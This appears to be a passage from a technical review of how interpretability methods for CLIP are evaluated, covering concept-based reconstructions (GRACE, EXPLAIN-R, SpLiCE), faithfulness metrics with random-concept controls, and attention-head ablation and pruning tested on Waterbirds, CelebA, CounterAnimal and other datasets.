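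$$w_j = \frac{\exp(g_j a_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(g_k a_k/\tau)}, \qquad \tilde{z} = \Big(\sum_j w_j c_j\Big) Q$$

The matrix *Q* rotates the word vectors towards the region where CLIP places images. A rotation leaves the similarities between concepts unchanged, so "rose" and "tulip" stay as distinct as they were before.

Synonyms get similar scores, so without the volume control they would fill the description with near-duplicates. Peirone and colleagues sorted a vocabulary into 120 groups of related words. The top 25 concepts for each class covered a median of 16 groups with the control and 9 without it.

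The descriptions are still long. CLIP's image-text similarities are rarely far above 0.3, and GRACE uses *τ* = 0.05, so a concept at 0.3 gets at most e<sup>6</sup>, or about 400, times the weight of a concept at zero. With 18,490 concepts in the vocabulary, it takes about 46 concepts at 0.3 to make up half of the total weight. In a version for videos, with 2,139 concepts, the top 50 made up 73% of the weight.

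The main part of GRACE's training loss has two terms, for embeddings scaled to length 1:

$$-\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(\tilde{z}_i \cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\tilde{z}_i \cdot z_k/\tau)} \;+\; \sum_{i,j} \big(\tilde{z}_i \cdot \tilde{z}_j - z_i \cdot z_j\big)^2$$

The first term pulls each reconstructed embedding closer to its own original than to any other original in the batch. The second keeps the similarity between each pair of images the same as before.

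The second term alone wouldn't be enough. In the following example, a rotation has moved both image embeddings by the same angle, and the class text embeddings are (1, 0) for "rose" and (0, 1) for "tulip".

| Image | Original embedding | Prediction | Rotated embedding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rose | (0.80, 0.60) | Rose | (0.60, 0.80) | Tulip |
| A tulip | (0.60, 0.80) | Tulip | (0.35, 0.94) | Tulip |

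The similarity between the two images is 0.96 before and after, so the second term is zero even though the rose now has the wrong label. The rose's new embedding coincides with the tulip's original one, so the first term penalizes the mistake, but only if the tulip is in the same batch. GRACE trains on batches of 512 ImageNet images, and ImageNet has very few flower classes, so a batch will contain at most a handful of flowers, and neither term does much to keep flower species apart.

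One smaller term favours short descriptions, and another favours similar descriptions for images of the same class. The second term uses ImageNet's labels, so GRACE's scores are strictly zero-shot only on other datasets.

### The order reverses on flowers and food

Peirone and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet with a CLIP ViT-B/32 and tested them unchanged on Flowers102 and Food101, which have about a hundred classes each. The table gives accuracy, with prediction agreement in brackets.

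| Method | ImageNet | Flowers102 | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.92% | 63.39% | 80.88% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.77% (50.19%) | 15.51% (16.59%) | 45.86% (45.81%) |
| GRACE | 48.04% (60.15%) | 32.14% (41.78%) | 62.67% (66.83%) |

GRACE keeps 78% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, 77% on food and 51% on flowers. EXPLAIN-R keeps 82% on ImageNet, 57% on food and 24% on flowers, where it misclassifies five out of six images. Someone who chose between them by ImageNet accuracy would therefore pick EXPLAIN-R, which does worse on both food and flowers.

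GRACE consistently has higher agreement than SpLiCE and EXPLAIN-R, but EXPLAIN-R is 2.7 points more accurate than GRACE on ImageNet. Peirone and colleagues' claim that GRACE "consistently outperforms" both methods in accuracy as well as agreement is therefore incorrect for ImageNet accuracy.

GRACE's agreement on flowers is low in absolute terms too. If a user wants to know why CLIP called a photograph a foxglove, GRACE will more often than not give a description that leads to a different flower. Agreement could have been as high as 69% given the two accuracies, so the accuracy gap explains only part of the disagreement.

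The SAE that Meta's researchers tested on twelve datasets also lost the most on flowers, though only 3.8 points. Methods that use words probably struggle with flowers partly because their vocabularies lack the species names. Many dishes in Food101 have names that appear in ordinary captions, but few people who photograph a flower add its species. SpLiCE, whose vocabulary comes from LAION's captions, shows the same pattern, with 52% agreement on food and 26% on flowers.

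When Peirone and colleagues also tried LAION's vocabulary in GRACE, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on ImageNet and 1.1 on food. On flowers, it fell from 32.1% to 25.1%, and agreement fell from 41.8% to 31.9%. They concluded that GRACE is robust to the choice of vocabulary, but the choice matters a good deal on flowers, which a test on ImageNet alone would have missed.

The swap also makes the comparison with SpLiCE fairer, because both methods then use words from the same source. GRACE still matches CLIP's predictions more often than SpLiCE does on all three datasets, but its lead on flowers shrinks from 16 points to 6.

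Hoang-Xuan and colleagues report that EXPLAIN-R is more faithful than their baseline. That seems to conflict with these results, where SpLiCE has slightly higher agreement than EXPLAIN-R on ImageNet and much higher agreement on flowers. The difference is in the training. When EXPLAIN-R is trained separately on each dataset, its agreement is 53% on ImageNet, 38% on flowers and 64% on food, higher than SpLiCE's on all three. Its advantage on flowers and food depends on training on images from those datasets.

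### Correct answers that CLIP didn't give

EXPLAIN-R's figures in brackets are odd. On ImageNet, it matches the true label on 50.8% of the images and CLIP's prediction on 50.2%. CLIP is wrong on 38% of these images, so a good copy of CLIP should match CLIP's predictions more often than the true labels, as GRACE does by 12 percentage points.

This is probably because BLIP-2 also processes the image. If its captions mention a "husky", EXPLAIN-R can choose the right breed even where CLIP's embedding would give the wrong one. This improves accuracy but doesn't explain much about CLIP.

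Peirone and colleagues tested this by replacing the caption words in EXPLAIN-R with the vocabulary entries most similar to CLIP's image embedding, leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

| Dataset | EXPLAIN-R with captions | EXPLAIN-R with CLIP's similarities | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50.8% (50.2%) | **52.5%** (67.7%) | 48.0% (60.2%) |
| Flowers102 | 15.5% (16.6%) | 26.7% (35.0%) | **32.1%** (41.8%) |
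| Food101 | 45.9% (45.8%) | 55.7% (61.0%) | **62.7%** (66.8%) |

Agreement rose sharply everywhere and is now well above accuracy, as expected of a copy. The captions account for about two thirds of GRACE's lead on flowers. They may have been too vague to name the species.

This version is the cleanest evidence that the ranking depends on the dataset, because both methods now start from the same information. EXPLAIN-R beats GRACE in both accuracy and agreement on ImageNet, but loses to it in both on flowers and food. The choice of measure on ImageNet therefore doesn't fully explain the reversal. GRACE's training seems to carry over better to new images, although the experiment doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

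### Retrieval: the same accuracy with different results

Captions affect retrieval even more. The next table shows how often the right match came first. The brackets show agreement, which here is the share of searches in which the method and CLIP rank the same result first.

| Search | CLIP | EXPLAIN-R | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, caption for an image | 67.2% | 45.7% (44.5%) | 48.5% (55.2%) |
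| Flickr30k, image for a caption | 63.6% | 49.3% (42.5%) | 42.8% (51.8%) |
| MSCOCO, caption for an image | 51.9% | 44.2% (46.7%) | 41.8% (54.8%) |
| MSCOCO, image for a caption | 47.5% | 47.4% (39.7%) | 33.6% (47.4%) |

In the last row, EXPLAIN-R retains almost exactly 100% of CLIP's accuracy, yet its first image differs from CLIP's in six out of ten searches. GRACE finds far fewer of the right images but still resembles CLIP more closely. EXPLAIN-R would be the better choice for an image-search product, and GRACE would be better for studying what CLIP's embeddings contain.

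After training on Flickr30k, EXPLAIN-R ranked the right caption first for 74.5% of the images, 7 points more than CLIP. An explanation that is more accurate than the model it explains must be getting information from somewhere else. When CLIP's similarities replaced the captions, the version trained on ImageNet ranked the right caption first less often on Flickr30k (37.8%, down from 45.7%) but agreed with CLIP slightly more often.

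Peirone and colleagues also trained a version of GRACE that added EXPLAIN-R's caption loss to its own. This raised retrieval accuracy by 1 to 4 points and agreement by 2 to 7. But accuracy on flowers fell from 32.1% to 28.8%, so fitting the embeddings more closely to ImageNet's captions didn't help with subjects those captions rarely mention.

### Why GRACE does well on unfamiliar ImageNet classes

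One experiment seems to contradict the losses on flowers. Peirone and colleagues split ImageNet's classes in five different ways, each time making the concepts in the training and test classes as different as possible, though some common concepts occur almost everywhere and couldn't be separated. On the test classes, GRACE came very close to a version trained on all the classes, and the researchers conclude that GRACE is robust to severe shifts in concepts.

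Both results can be true, because the experiment compares one version of GRACE with another. The total loss on a set of classes has two parts:

$$A_{\text{CLIP}} - A_{\text{split}} = (A_{\text{CLIP}} - A_{\text{all}}) + (A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{split}})$$

Here *A*<sub>all</sub> is the accuracy of GRACE after training on every class, and *A*<sub>split</sub> is its accuracy after training on only some of them. The experiment shows that the second part is small. The first part is 14 points on the full ImageNet test, and no choice of split would reveal it. GRACE loses 31 points on Flowers102, and nobody has measured how much of that loss comes from each part.

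The unfamiliar classes are also closer to the data GRACE was fitted on than their name suggests. Their photographs come from the same collection, and the vocabulary comes from captions of ImageNet images. If Peirone and colleagues kept one vocabulary for all the splits, it already included words for the classes that GRACE hadn't seen. In that case, the test measures whether GRACE can use familiar words for new classes, whereas Flowers102 requires it to distinguish a hundred species for which it may have no words.

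EZPC lost almost no accuracy when transferred from ImageNet-100 to birds, but that test was easier for the same reason: EZPC's concept space included phrases for the birds.

Training GRACE on flower photographs with the same vocabulary would help show whether its training images or its vocabulary caused the low accuracy. Accuracy would rise close to CLIP's if the images were the problem, and stay low if the vocabulary was. EXPLAIN-R's results suggest that both matter. Training on flowers raised its agreement with CLIP from 17% to 38%, but it still disagreed with CLIP on most of the images.

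### Random concepts as a control

GRACE makes a good case for using agreement as a measure, but agreement can be high for the wrong reasons. In a CVPR 2026 study of concept-based explanations, Kumar and Narendra Ahuja found that some evaluations report high agreement even when the concepts or their importance scores are random.

They set three requirements for a surrogate, the procedure that computes the output from the explanation. It should be simple, because a reader has to make the same step from concepts to prediction. It should use everything in the explanation, including each concept's importance. And the comparison should cover the scores of all classes.

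Their own measure, SURF, computes the score of class *k* as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y}_k = \sum_j \alpha_{k,j}\, p_{k,j}$$

where *p<sub>k,j</sub>* is the strength of concept *j* in the image and *α<sub>k,j</sub>* is its importance for the class. SURF then reports two errors. One is the average difference between the model's class scores and the surrogate's. The other uses the class probabilities *q* and *q̂* of the two:

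$$\text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - \hat{q}_k|$$

This is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

To compare SURF with two older measures, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations of known quality for a ResNet-50 that classifies Caltech-101's objects. For a perfect explanation, they used the weights of the model's last layer as the concepts and importance scores. They then randomized the importance scores, and finally the concepts as well. The table shows agreement with the model, with the probability error in brackets, averaged over ten runs.

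| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% (0.000) | 9.0% (0.865) | 100% (0.000) |
| Random importance | 100% (0.000) | 9.0% (0.865) | 97.5% (0.862) |
| Random concepts and importance | 3.3% (0.882) | 97.6% (0.125) | 1.3% (0.883) |

ICE's measure rebuilds the embedding from the concepts and passes it to the model's last layer, much as most tests of CLIP methods do. It detects random concepts but doesn't use the importance scores, so nonsense scores don't affect the result. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small neural network, with about a million parameters, to rebuild the embedding. With random concepts, it reached 97.6% agreement.

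The 9.0% for a perfect explanation is suspicious, since perfect concepts contain everything the network needs. The training probably failed in that case, and a second version with a different training loss scored about 6% in every row. The experiment still justifies the control, because it shows that a trained surrogate can reproduce nearly all the predictions without meaningful concepts. It doesn't show that trained surrogates usually do better with random concepts.

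The second row is another reason to compare all the classes. With random importance scores, SURF's surrogate still chose the model's top class 97.5% of the time, but the rank correlation across classes was only 0.13.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods, mostly with five concepts per class. These are four of the results for the same ResNet-50:

| Method | Agreement | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
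| HU-MCD | **99.7%** | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| SAE | 99.2% | **0.195** |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |

The four methods agree with the model about equally often, but the SAE's probability error is about half of HU-MCD's and a third of ICE's. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, which seems harsh on the SAE here. A user who cares only about the predicted label could reasonably prefer agreement as the metric. The choice of metric matters more on another network, InceptionV3, where the SAE had the lowest probability error (0.226) but agreed with the model on only 72% of the images, compared with 89% for MCD.

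### Does the criticism apply to CLIP?

Kumar and Ahuja tested only models whose last layer had learned one fixed task, not CLIP. Besides ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, they used VGG11 for objects, MobileNetV2 for facial attributes, and a vision transformer that estimates age.

Their formula fits zero-shot classification well all the same, because the class texts do the work of the last layer. Apart from a scale factor that is the same for all classes, GRACE's score for a class with text embedding *t<sub>k</sub>* is

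$$\tilde{z} \cdot t_k = \sum_j w_j \,(c_j Q \cdot t_k)$$

This is the same kind of weighted sum that SURF uses, with *w<sub>j</sub>* as the strength of the concept and *c<sub>j</sub>Q* · *t<sub>k</sub>* as its importance. SpLiCE also uses such a sum, without the rotation, except that it adds back the image average. The complaint about complicated surrogates therefore doesn't apply to this last step, although a sum over thousands of concepts is too long for a reader to work out in their head.

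The freedom in GRACE comes earlier, in the network that sets the volume controls. That network reads the whole image embedding, and training could lead it to mark a kind of image with whatever concepts happen to reduce the loss. Agreement could still be high if this happened.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take random concepts seriously for CLIP in particular. They replaced the concepts with random directions in the embedding space of a CLIP ResNet-50 and trained a CIFAR-100 classifier on the results. With more random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier that uses no concepts. Methods with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random directions.

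If the embeddings vary in only *m* dimensions, *m* random projections are almost always enough to recover the original embedding by solving a set of linear equations. A trained classifier can therefore learn to undo the projection, whatever the directions mean.

A zero-shot test makes this harder because the class texts are fixed, so nothing after the description can learn to decode it. This probably explains why SpLiCE, which trains nothing, did clearly worse with random directions than with words when its descriptions were short. GRACE and EXPLAIN-R have trained parts, so it is hard to predict how they would do with random directions. Peirone and colleagues swapped one vocabulary of real words for another but didn't try a meaningless one.

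A fair control for GRACE would replace the word embeddings with random vectors that have the same average and spread, retrain everything, and repeat the tests on ImageNet, flowers and food. Similar accuracy would mean that the words contribute little. Without retraining, the test would be too easy for GRACE to pass, because *Q* and the volume controls would no longer fit the vocabulary and accuracy would collapse whether or not the words contribute much.

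Peirone and colleagues offer other evidence that GRACE's weights are meaningful. For 610 pairs of videos, they measured how similar the two videos' weights were and compared this with human ratings of similarity. The rank correlation was 0.56, against 0.52 for the original model, which they scored by comparing each video with the other's caption. This result is encouraging, but the test, like the concept-removal test for EZPC, would give the same result if the concepts' names were shuffled.

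A comparison of all of CLIP's class scores should keep the large constant that multiplies its similarities. Without that constant, the probability error would be tiny for almost any method, as the KL divergence was for EZPC.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested what happens when a method learns concepts on one kind of image and applies them to another, as GRACE does with flowers. They used computer-generated shapes, so they knew the true concepts in every image. Concept detectors trained on abstract patterns were right 98% of the time on such patterns and 77% of the time on the shapes. A classifier trained on the detectors' output still scored 100%, but a classifier that applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes scored 21%.

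The trained classifier had adapted to the detectors' mistakes and so hid them. Fixed class texts can't adapt, so zero-shot accuracy on a new dataset is a stricter test of transferred concepts than the accuracy of a classifier trained on those concepts. A flower classifier trained on GRACE's embeddings might have hidden much of the 31-point loss.

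## Removing attention heads and concepts: tests on subgroups

Researchers can use what they learn about CLIP to edit it, for example by removing the parts that respond to the scenery behind a bird. Retained accuracy alone can't show whether such an edit worked, because the edit is supposed to change some predictions.

### Splitting the embedding into attention heads

A vision transformer's image embedding is a sum of the outputs of its layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split it into one contribution per attention head and a remainder:

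$$v = \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h} + r$$

Here *c<sub>l,h</sub>* is the contribution of head *h* in layer *l*. The remainder *r* comes mainly from the MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately. Every contribution is a vector in the shared image-text space, so researchers can compare a single head's output with a sentence.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which contributions matter by mean ablation, which replaces each contribution with its average over ImageNet's validation images. An ablated head adds the same vector to every image, so it can no longer help to tell images apart. Mean-ablating all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14, from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. Ablating the early attention layers also made little difference, but ablating the last four lowered accuracy drastically.

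These results cover only what each part adds directly to the embedding. The MLPs still passed their output to later layers, so CLIP may still depend on them heavily. The averages also came from the same images as the test. An average ImageNet contribution may be a poor substitute on satellite images, where accuracy could fall further.

An algorithm called TextSpan then labelled the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. It starts with 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output, removes that direction and repeats the search. The top descriptions for one head were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", so that head seems to specialise in shapes. Other heads specialise in colours, letters or places, but many have no clear role.

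Describing each head with 60 of these directions, and replacing everything else with its average, gave 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet. This is limited evidence for the labels, because a head in this model can write in only 64 dimensions, so 60 directions of almost any kind would capture most of its output. The comparison with random directions is more informative, and the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy at every number of directions tested.

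### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of either water or land, and the model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026), Waterbirds and CelebA made worst-group accuracy the standard measure of reliance on irrelevant cues, and later datasets such as UrbanCars and MetaShifts extended the approach. The misleading cue is in the background in Waterbirds, but in CelebA it is part of the person, such as blond hair.

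This invented example shows how replacing a head's output with its average can help or hurt. Each number is the "waterbird" score minus the "landbird" score, so the model predicts "waterbird" when the total is positive. The location head's average is zero.

| Image | Rest of the model | Location head | Total before | Total after averaging the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02, wrong | −0.03, right |
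| Waterbird on land | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02, wrong | +0.03, right |
| Blurred waterbird on water | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04, right | −0.01, wrong |

Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan descriptions, picked out the heads that describe places, and averaged their contributions. These are the accuracies before and after:

| Group | Test images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
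| Landbirds on land | 2,255 | 96.1% → 94.3% | 94.8% → 94.9% | 96.4% → 98.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 2,255 | **45.6% → 57.5%** | **47.7% → 72.9%** | 71.0% → 87.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 642 | 86.1% → 80.5% | 93.1% → 92.1% | 69.8% → 62.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 63.5% → 81.6% | 66.2% → 77.8% | **37.2% → 43.3%** |
| All images | 5,794 | about 72% → 77% | 73.1% → 84.2% | 77.0% → 84.1% |

Bold marks the worst group. The overall figures for ViT-B/16 are calculated from its four groups, because the published ones (76.7% and 83.8%) don't match the groups' results.

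The edit worked best on ViT-L/14, where worst-group accuracy rose by 25 points. ViT-H/14 still misclassifies most waterbirds on land, although its overall accuracy rose by 7 points. Accuracy on waterbirds on water fell in all three models. This drop may only reflect the loss of the water background as a helpful cue, as in the last row of the invented example. Testing the same birds on a plain background would show whether the models had also become worse at recognising the birds.

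As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues averaged ten random heads and reported the best of five attempts. This raised worst-group accuracy in ViT-L/14 by 10 points, to 57.7%, without any labels. Reporting the best attempt favours the control, but targeted edits clearly need to be compared with random ones.

Removing learned concepts can also improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report that leaving background concepts out of their reconstructions improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. On camera-trap photographs, accuracy rose from 6.2% with the original embeddings to 18.8%.

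Gains in small groups should be interpreted carefully. When Joseph and colleagues switched off SAE features for blond hair, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Their scores for this group are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group has 180 photographs and that the gain was six more correct. On Waterbirds, the gain from 22.4% to 24.6% was 14 of 642 birds. Both results are the best from twelve layers and several SAEs. Under a looser rule that allowed losses of up to 4% in the other groups, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds.

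### Why an edit needs two tests

An edit that removes background information should leave the model unable to tell land from water but otherwise as capable as before. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds doesn't directly measure either of these effects.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, came close to running the first test. They looked for heads that contribute more to wrong predictions than to right ones when the bird and background don't match. They then tested the model on naming the background instead of the bird. Averaging these heads lowered accuracy on this task much less than averaging a different set identified from the background task itself. They conclude that the first set links the background to the type of bird, while the second recognises the background. An edit can therefore improve worst-group accuracy while leaving most of the background information in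 the embedding.

Their results also show why the second test matters. They tested removing TextSpan-labelled heads on both Waterbirds and CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs from 45 ImageNet classes. CounterAnimal's "hard" half shows the animals against backgrounds on which CLIP does worse, for example a polar bear away from snow.

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | CounterAnimal, hard half |
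|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% → 62.3% | 54.8% → 52.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5% → 61.8% | 66.1% → 62.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 50.3% → 58.7% | 72.7% → 71.4% |

The edit helped on Waterbirds and hurt on CounterAnimal in every model, although both datasets are supposed to measure reliance on backgrounds. Telling dozens of animals apart probably requires information that telling two kinds of bird apart doesn't. Yeo and colleagues' own method, which also strengthens the heads that recognise the class, raised accuracy on the hard half by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Their figures for the easy half appear to use the unedited model throughout, so they don't show how any of the edits affected accuracy on animals in familiar surroundings.

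Joseph and colleagues did check for side effects in another experiment, on typographic attacks. In these attacks, someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on an object, and CLIP labels the object with that word. Switching off 495 of the 49,152 SAE features in the last layer raised accuracy on one set of attacked images from 54% to 79% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. That is a good result for photographs of objects, but ImageNet hardly tests reading, the ability most at risk from this edit. Handwritten digits, house numbers and printed words would be a much more demanding second test.

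### SpLiCE without glasses

Setting a word's weight to zero and rebuilding the embedding removes that concept from a SpLiCE description. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla and colleagues removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from the descriptions of CelebA portraits this way, then tested whether the model could still recognise glasses and gender.

| Version | Glasses | Gender |
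|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| SpLiCE, zero-shot | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| SpLiCE without glasses, zero-shot | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Trained classifier on SpLiCE's weights | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| The same classifier without glasses | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The right baseline for the edit is SpLiCE rather than CLIP, because SpLiCE was already somewhat less accurate than CLIP before any words were removed. Removing the words lowered zero-shot accuracy by 19 points on glasses and one point on gender. Bhalla and colleagues call the removal surgical, but the zero-shot scores support this better than the results from the trained classifier, which lost four points on gender.

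If half of the people in the test wore glasses, guessing would have an accuracy of 0.50. SpLiCE was 38 points above that before the edit and still 19 points above it afterwards, at 0.69, so the edit removed only half of its advantage over guessing. One likely reason is that other entries in the vocabulary carry the same information. A portrait may also have some weight on "sunglasses" or "professor", and setting "glasses" to zero doesn't change those weights.

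How to interpret the accuracy also depends on the share of people in the test sample who wear glasses. In CelebA as a whole, only about one person in fifteen does. On a sample with that balance, always answering "no glasses" would score about 93%, more than CLIP, and a fall to 69% could mean that the edited model was wrongly labeling many people as wearing glasses. Reporting accuracy separately for people with and without glasses would show whether this happened.

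The one-point loss on gender also needs breaking down. The edit doesn't change the embedding of a portrait that had no weight on the removed words, so the whole loss falls on portraits that did. If these made up a tenth of the sample, the loss among them would be ten points.

Gender is also only distantly related to glasses, and the edit is more likely to damage recognition of things that resemble glasses or share their name. ImageNet has classes for sunglasses and beer glasses, and the word "glasses" could contribute to the description of either. A two-attribute test on portraits doesn't cover these objects, age, hats, hairstyles or anything outside portraits. A better test would include concepts closely related to the removed one and a broad set of unrelated datasets.

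Bhalla and colleagues also removed words such as "forest" and "bamboo" from a trained Waterbirds classifier. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 97%. They list no results for the two groups of birds on water.

### Pruning the heads with the clearest labels

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, removed heads on a larger scale. They took TextSpan's top five descriptions for each head in the last four layers and used ChatGPT to name the concept that the descriptions share. They then used three other language models to check whether each description fits that concept. A head's consistency score is the number of descriptions, from zero to five, that all three models rated as fitting.

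They tested six CLIP models: a ViT-B/32, a ViT-B/16 and a ViT-L/14 from OpenAI, and the same three architectures from OpenCLIP. In each one, they switched off the heads with a score of five. Here are the results for two of OpenAI's models, with retained accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | ViT-B/16, 10 of 48 heads removed | ViT-L/14, 16 of 64 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1% → 63.9% (82%) | 86.9% → 86.3% (99%) |
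| CIFAR-100 | 68.2% → 51.7% (76%) | 78.3% → 75.7% (97%) |
| Food-101 | 88.7% → 76.4% (86%) | 93.1% → 90.8% (98%) |
| Oxford Pets | 52.7% → 49.1% (93%) | 61.8% → 62.0% (100%) |
| ImageNet-A | 49.9% → 25.5% (51%) | 70.4% → 68.2% (97%) |
| ImageNet-R | 77.4% → 55.5% (72%) | 87.9% → 86.6% (99%) |
| Country-211 | 22.8% → 10.7% (47%) | 31.9% → 23.2% (73%) |

The larger model, ViT-L/14, loses little accuracy except on Country-211, in the last row. The task in Country-211 is to identify the country where a photograph was taken, and nine of the sixteen heads removed from ViT-L/14 were labelled "locations". Someone who tested this edit only on objects, food and pets would have concluded that a quarter of the late heads are nearly redundant. The scores for pets are suspiciously low for CLIP even before pruning, so that row is less reliable.

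In a more targeted experiment on ViT-B/16, removing only location heads lowered accuracy on Country-211 from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. This is good evidence that the labels are meaningful. It also shows that whether removing location information counts as damage depends on the task, because the information that misleads a model classifying birds in Waterbirds is useful for classifying photographs by country.

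Madasu and colleagues report that removing inconsistent heads, those with scores of zero or one, does much less harm than removing consistent ones. That comparison is uneven because there are usually fewer inconsistent heads (four in OpenAI's ViT-B/16). On CIFAR-10, removing the inconsistent heads did more harm in three of the six models. In a fairer control, averaged over five runs, removing the consistent heads did more harm than removing an equal number of random heads.

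They also argue that the consistent heads carry social bias. They matched portraits to prompts for 104 occupations and measured how unevenly groups were represented in the top results. Their measure, MaxSkew, divides each group's share of the results by an equal share, takes the logarithm, and reports the largest value. If 75% of the top portraits for "nurse" show women, the value is ln(0.75/0.5) ≈ 0.41, or 41 when multiplied by 100.

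On the FairFace dataset, the skew fell in eleven of twelve comparisons and rose slightly in the other, which was for race in OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The largest fall was for race in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, from 64.6 to 55.6. Most of the changes for gender were small. In the same model, gender skew fell from 40.2 to 38.2, roughly like the larger group's share falling from 75% to 73%. On a second dataset, SocialCounterFactuals, gender skew in ViT-B/16 rose from 0.8 to 2.0, so the claim of a consistent reduction is too strong.

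A fall in skew can also come from damage to the model rather than from less bias. A model that returned portraits at random from a balanced collection would have almost no skew, even though it couldn't recognize a nurse. The largest fall came in the model that lost the most accuracy, so damage may explain some of the apparent gain in fairness. This can't be the whole explanation, since race skew also fell by more than six points in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, which lost much less accuracy on most datasets. Removing equal numbers of random heads in the bias test, as Madasu and colleagues did for accuracy, would help to separate damage from a real reduction in bias.

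### Backgrounds and invalid evidence

Even a complete set of accuracies doesn't show why a model was right or wrong. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) tried to measure how many of CLIP's errors come from backgrounds. Their method groups similar image patches into clusters, blocks the model's attention to each cluster in turn, and records how much the image's similarity to the class text falls. If the most important clusters lie mainly outside the object, they count the error as background-driven.

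With ViT-B/16, only 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet were of this kind. Confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape, accounted for 46.6%. On CounterAnimal, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. Backgrounds accounted for 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors, which is 2.0% of all the easy images and 3.4% of all the hard ones, so they explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. The losses that Yeo and colleagues found on CounterAnimal may therefore have little to do with backgrounds.

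Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, a dataset in which an image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 new settings, and tested 18 CLIP variants on it. Two models trained on DataComp's data, a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-B/16, were almost equally accurate on the new backgrounds (55.8% and 55.7%), but backgrounds drove 23.6% of the ViT-B/32's errors and 14.2% of the ViT-B/16's. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had similar accuracies when the object's size changed (25.0%) and when the viewpoint changed (26.1%), but backgrounds drove about twice as large a share of its errors when the size changed. These shares are less certain than the accuracies because they depend on the clustering method being right about which regions matter.

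Models can also make correct predictions by relying on the background. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two CLIP models and two other vision-language models on four datasets, using three methods. They computed a heatmap for each correct prediction and called the evidence valid if at least half of the heatmap's total weight fell on the object.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy in every case, but the share of correct predictions with valid evidence fell in 40 of the 48 comparisons. On ImageNet, full fine-tuning of CLIP's ViT-B/16 had these effects:

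| | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.3% | 81.2% | +17.9 |
| Correct with valid evidence | 55.1% | 67.4% | +12.3 |
| Correct with invalid evidence | 8.2% | 13.8% | +5.6 |

The last two rows follow from the published shares of 87.05% and 82.98%. Fine-tuning therefore produced more correct predictions based on valid evidence and more based on invalid evidence, with the latter accounting for nearly a third of the gain. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that the models learn during fine-tuning. The newly correct predictions may instead be for harder images with small objects, where a heatmap easily spills into the background. Comparing only the images that the model classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning would distinguish these explanations.

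The same comparison would be useful for an edited or reconstructed CLIP. Suppose the original and the new version both label a photograph "water ouzel", a bird that lives by streams, but the original relies on the bird and the new version relies on the stream. This would count as a success under both retained accuracy and prediction agreement.
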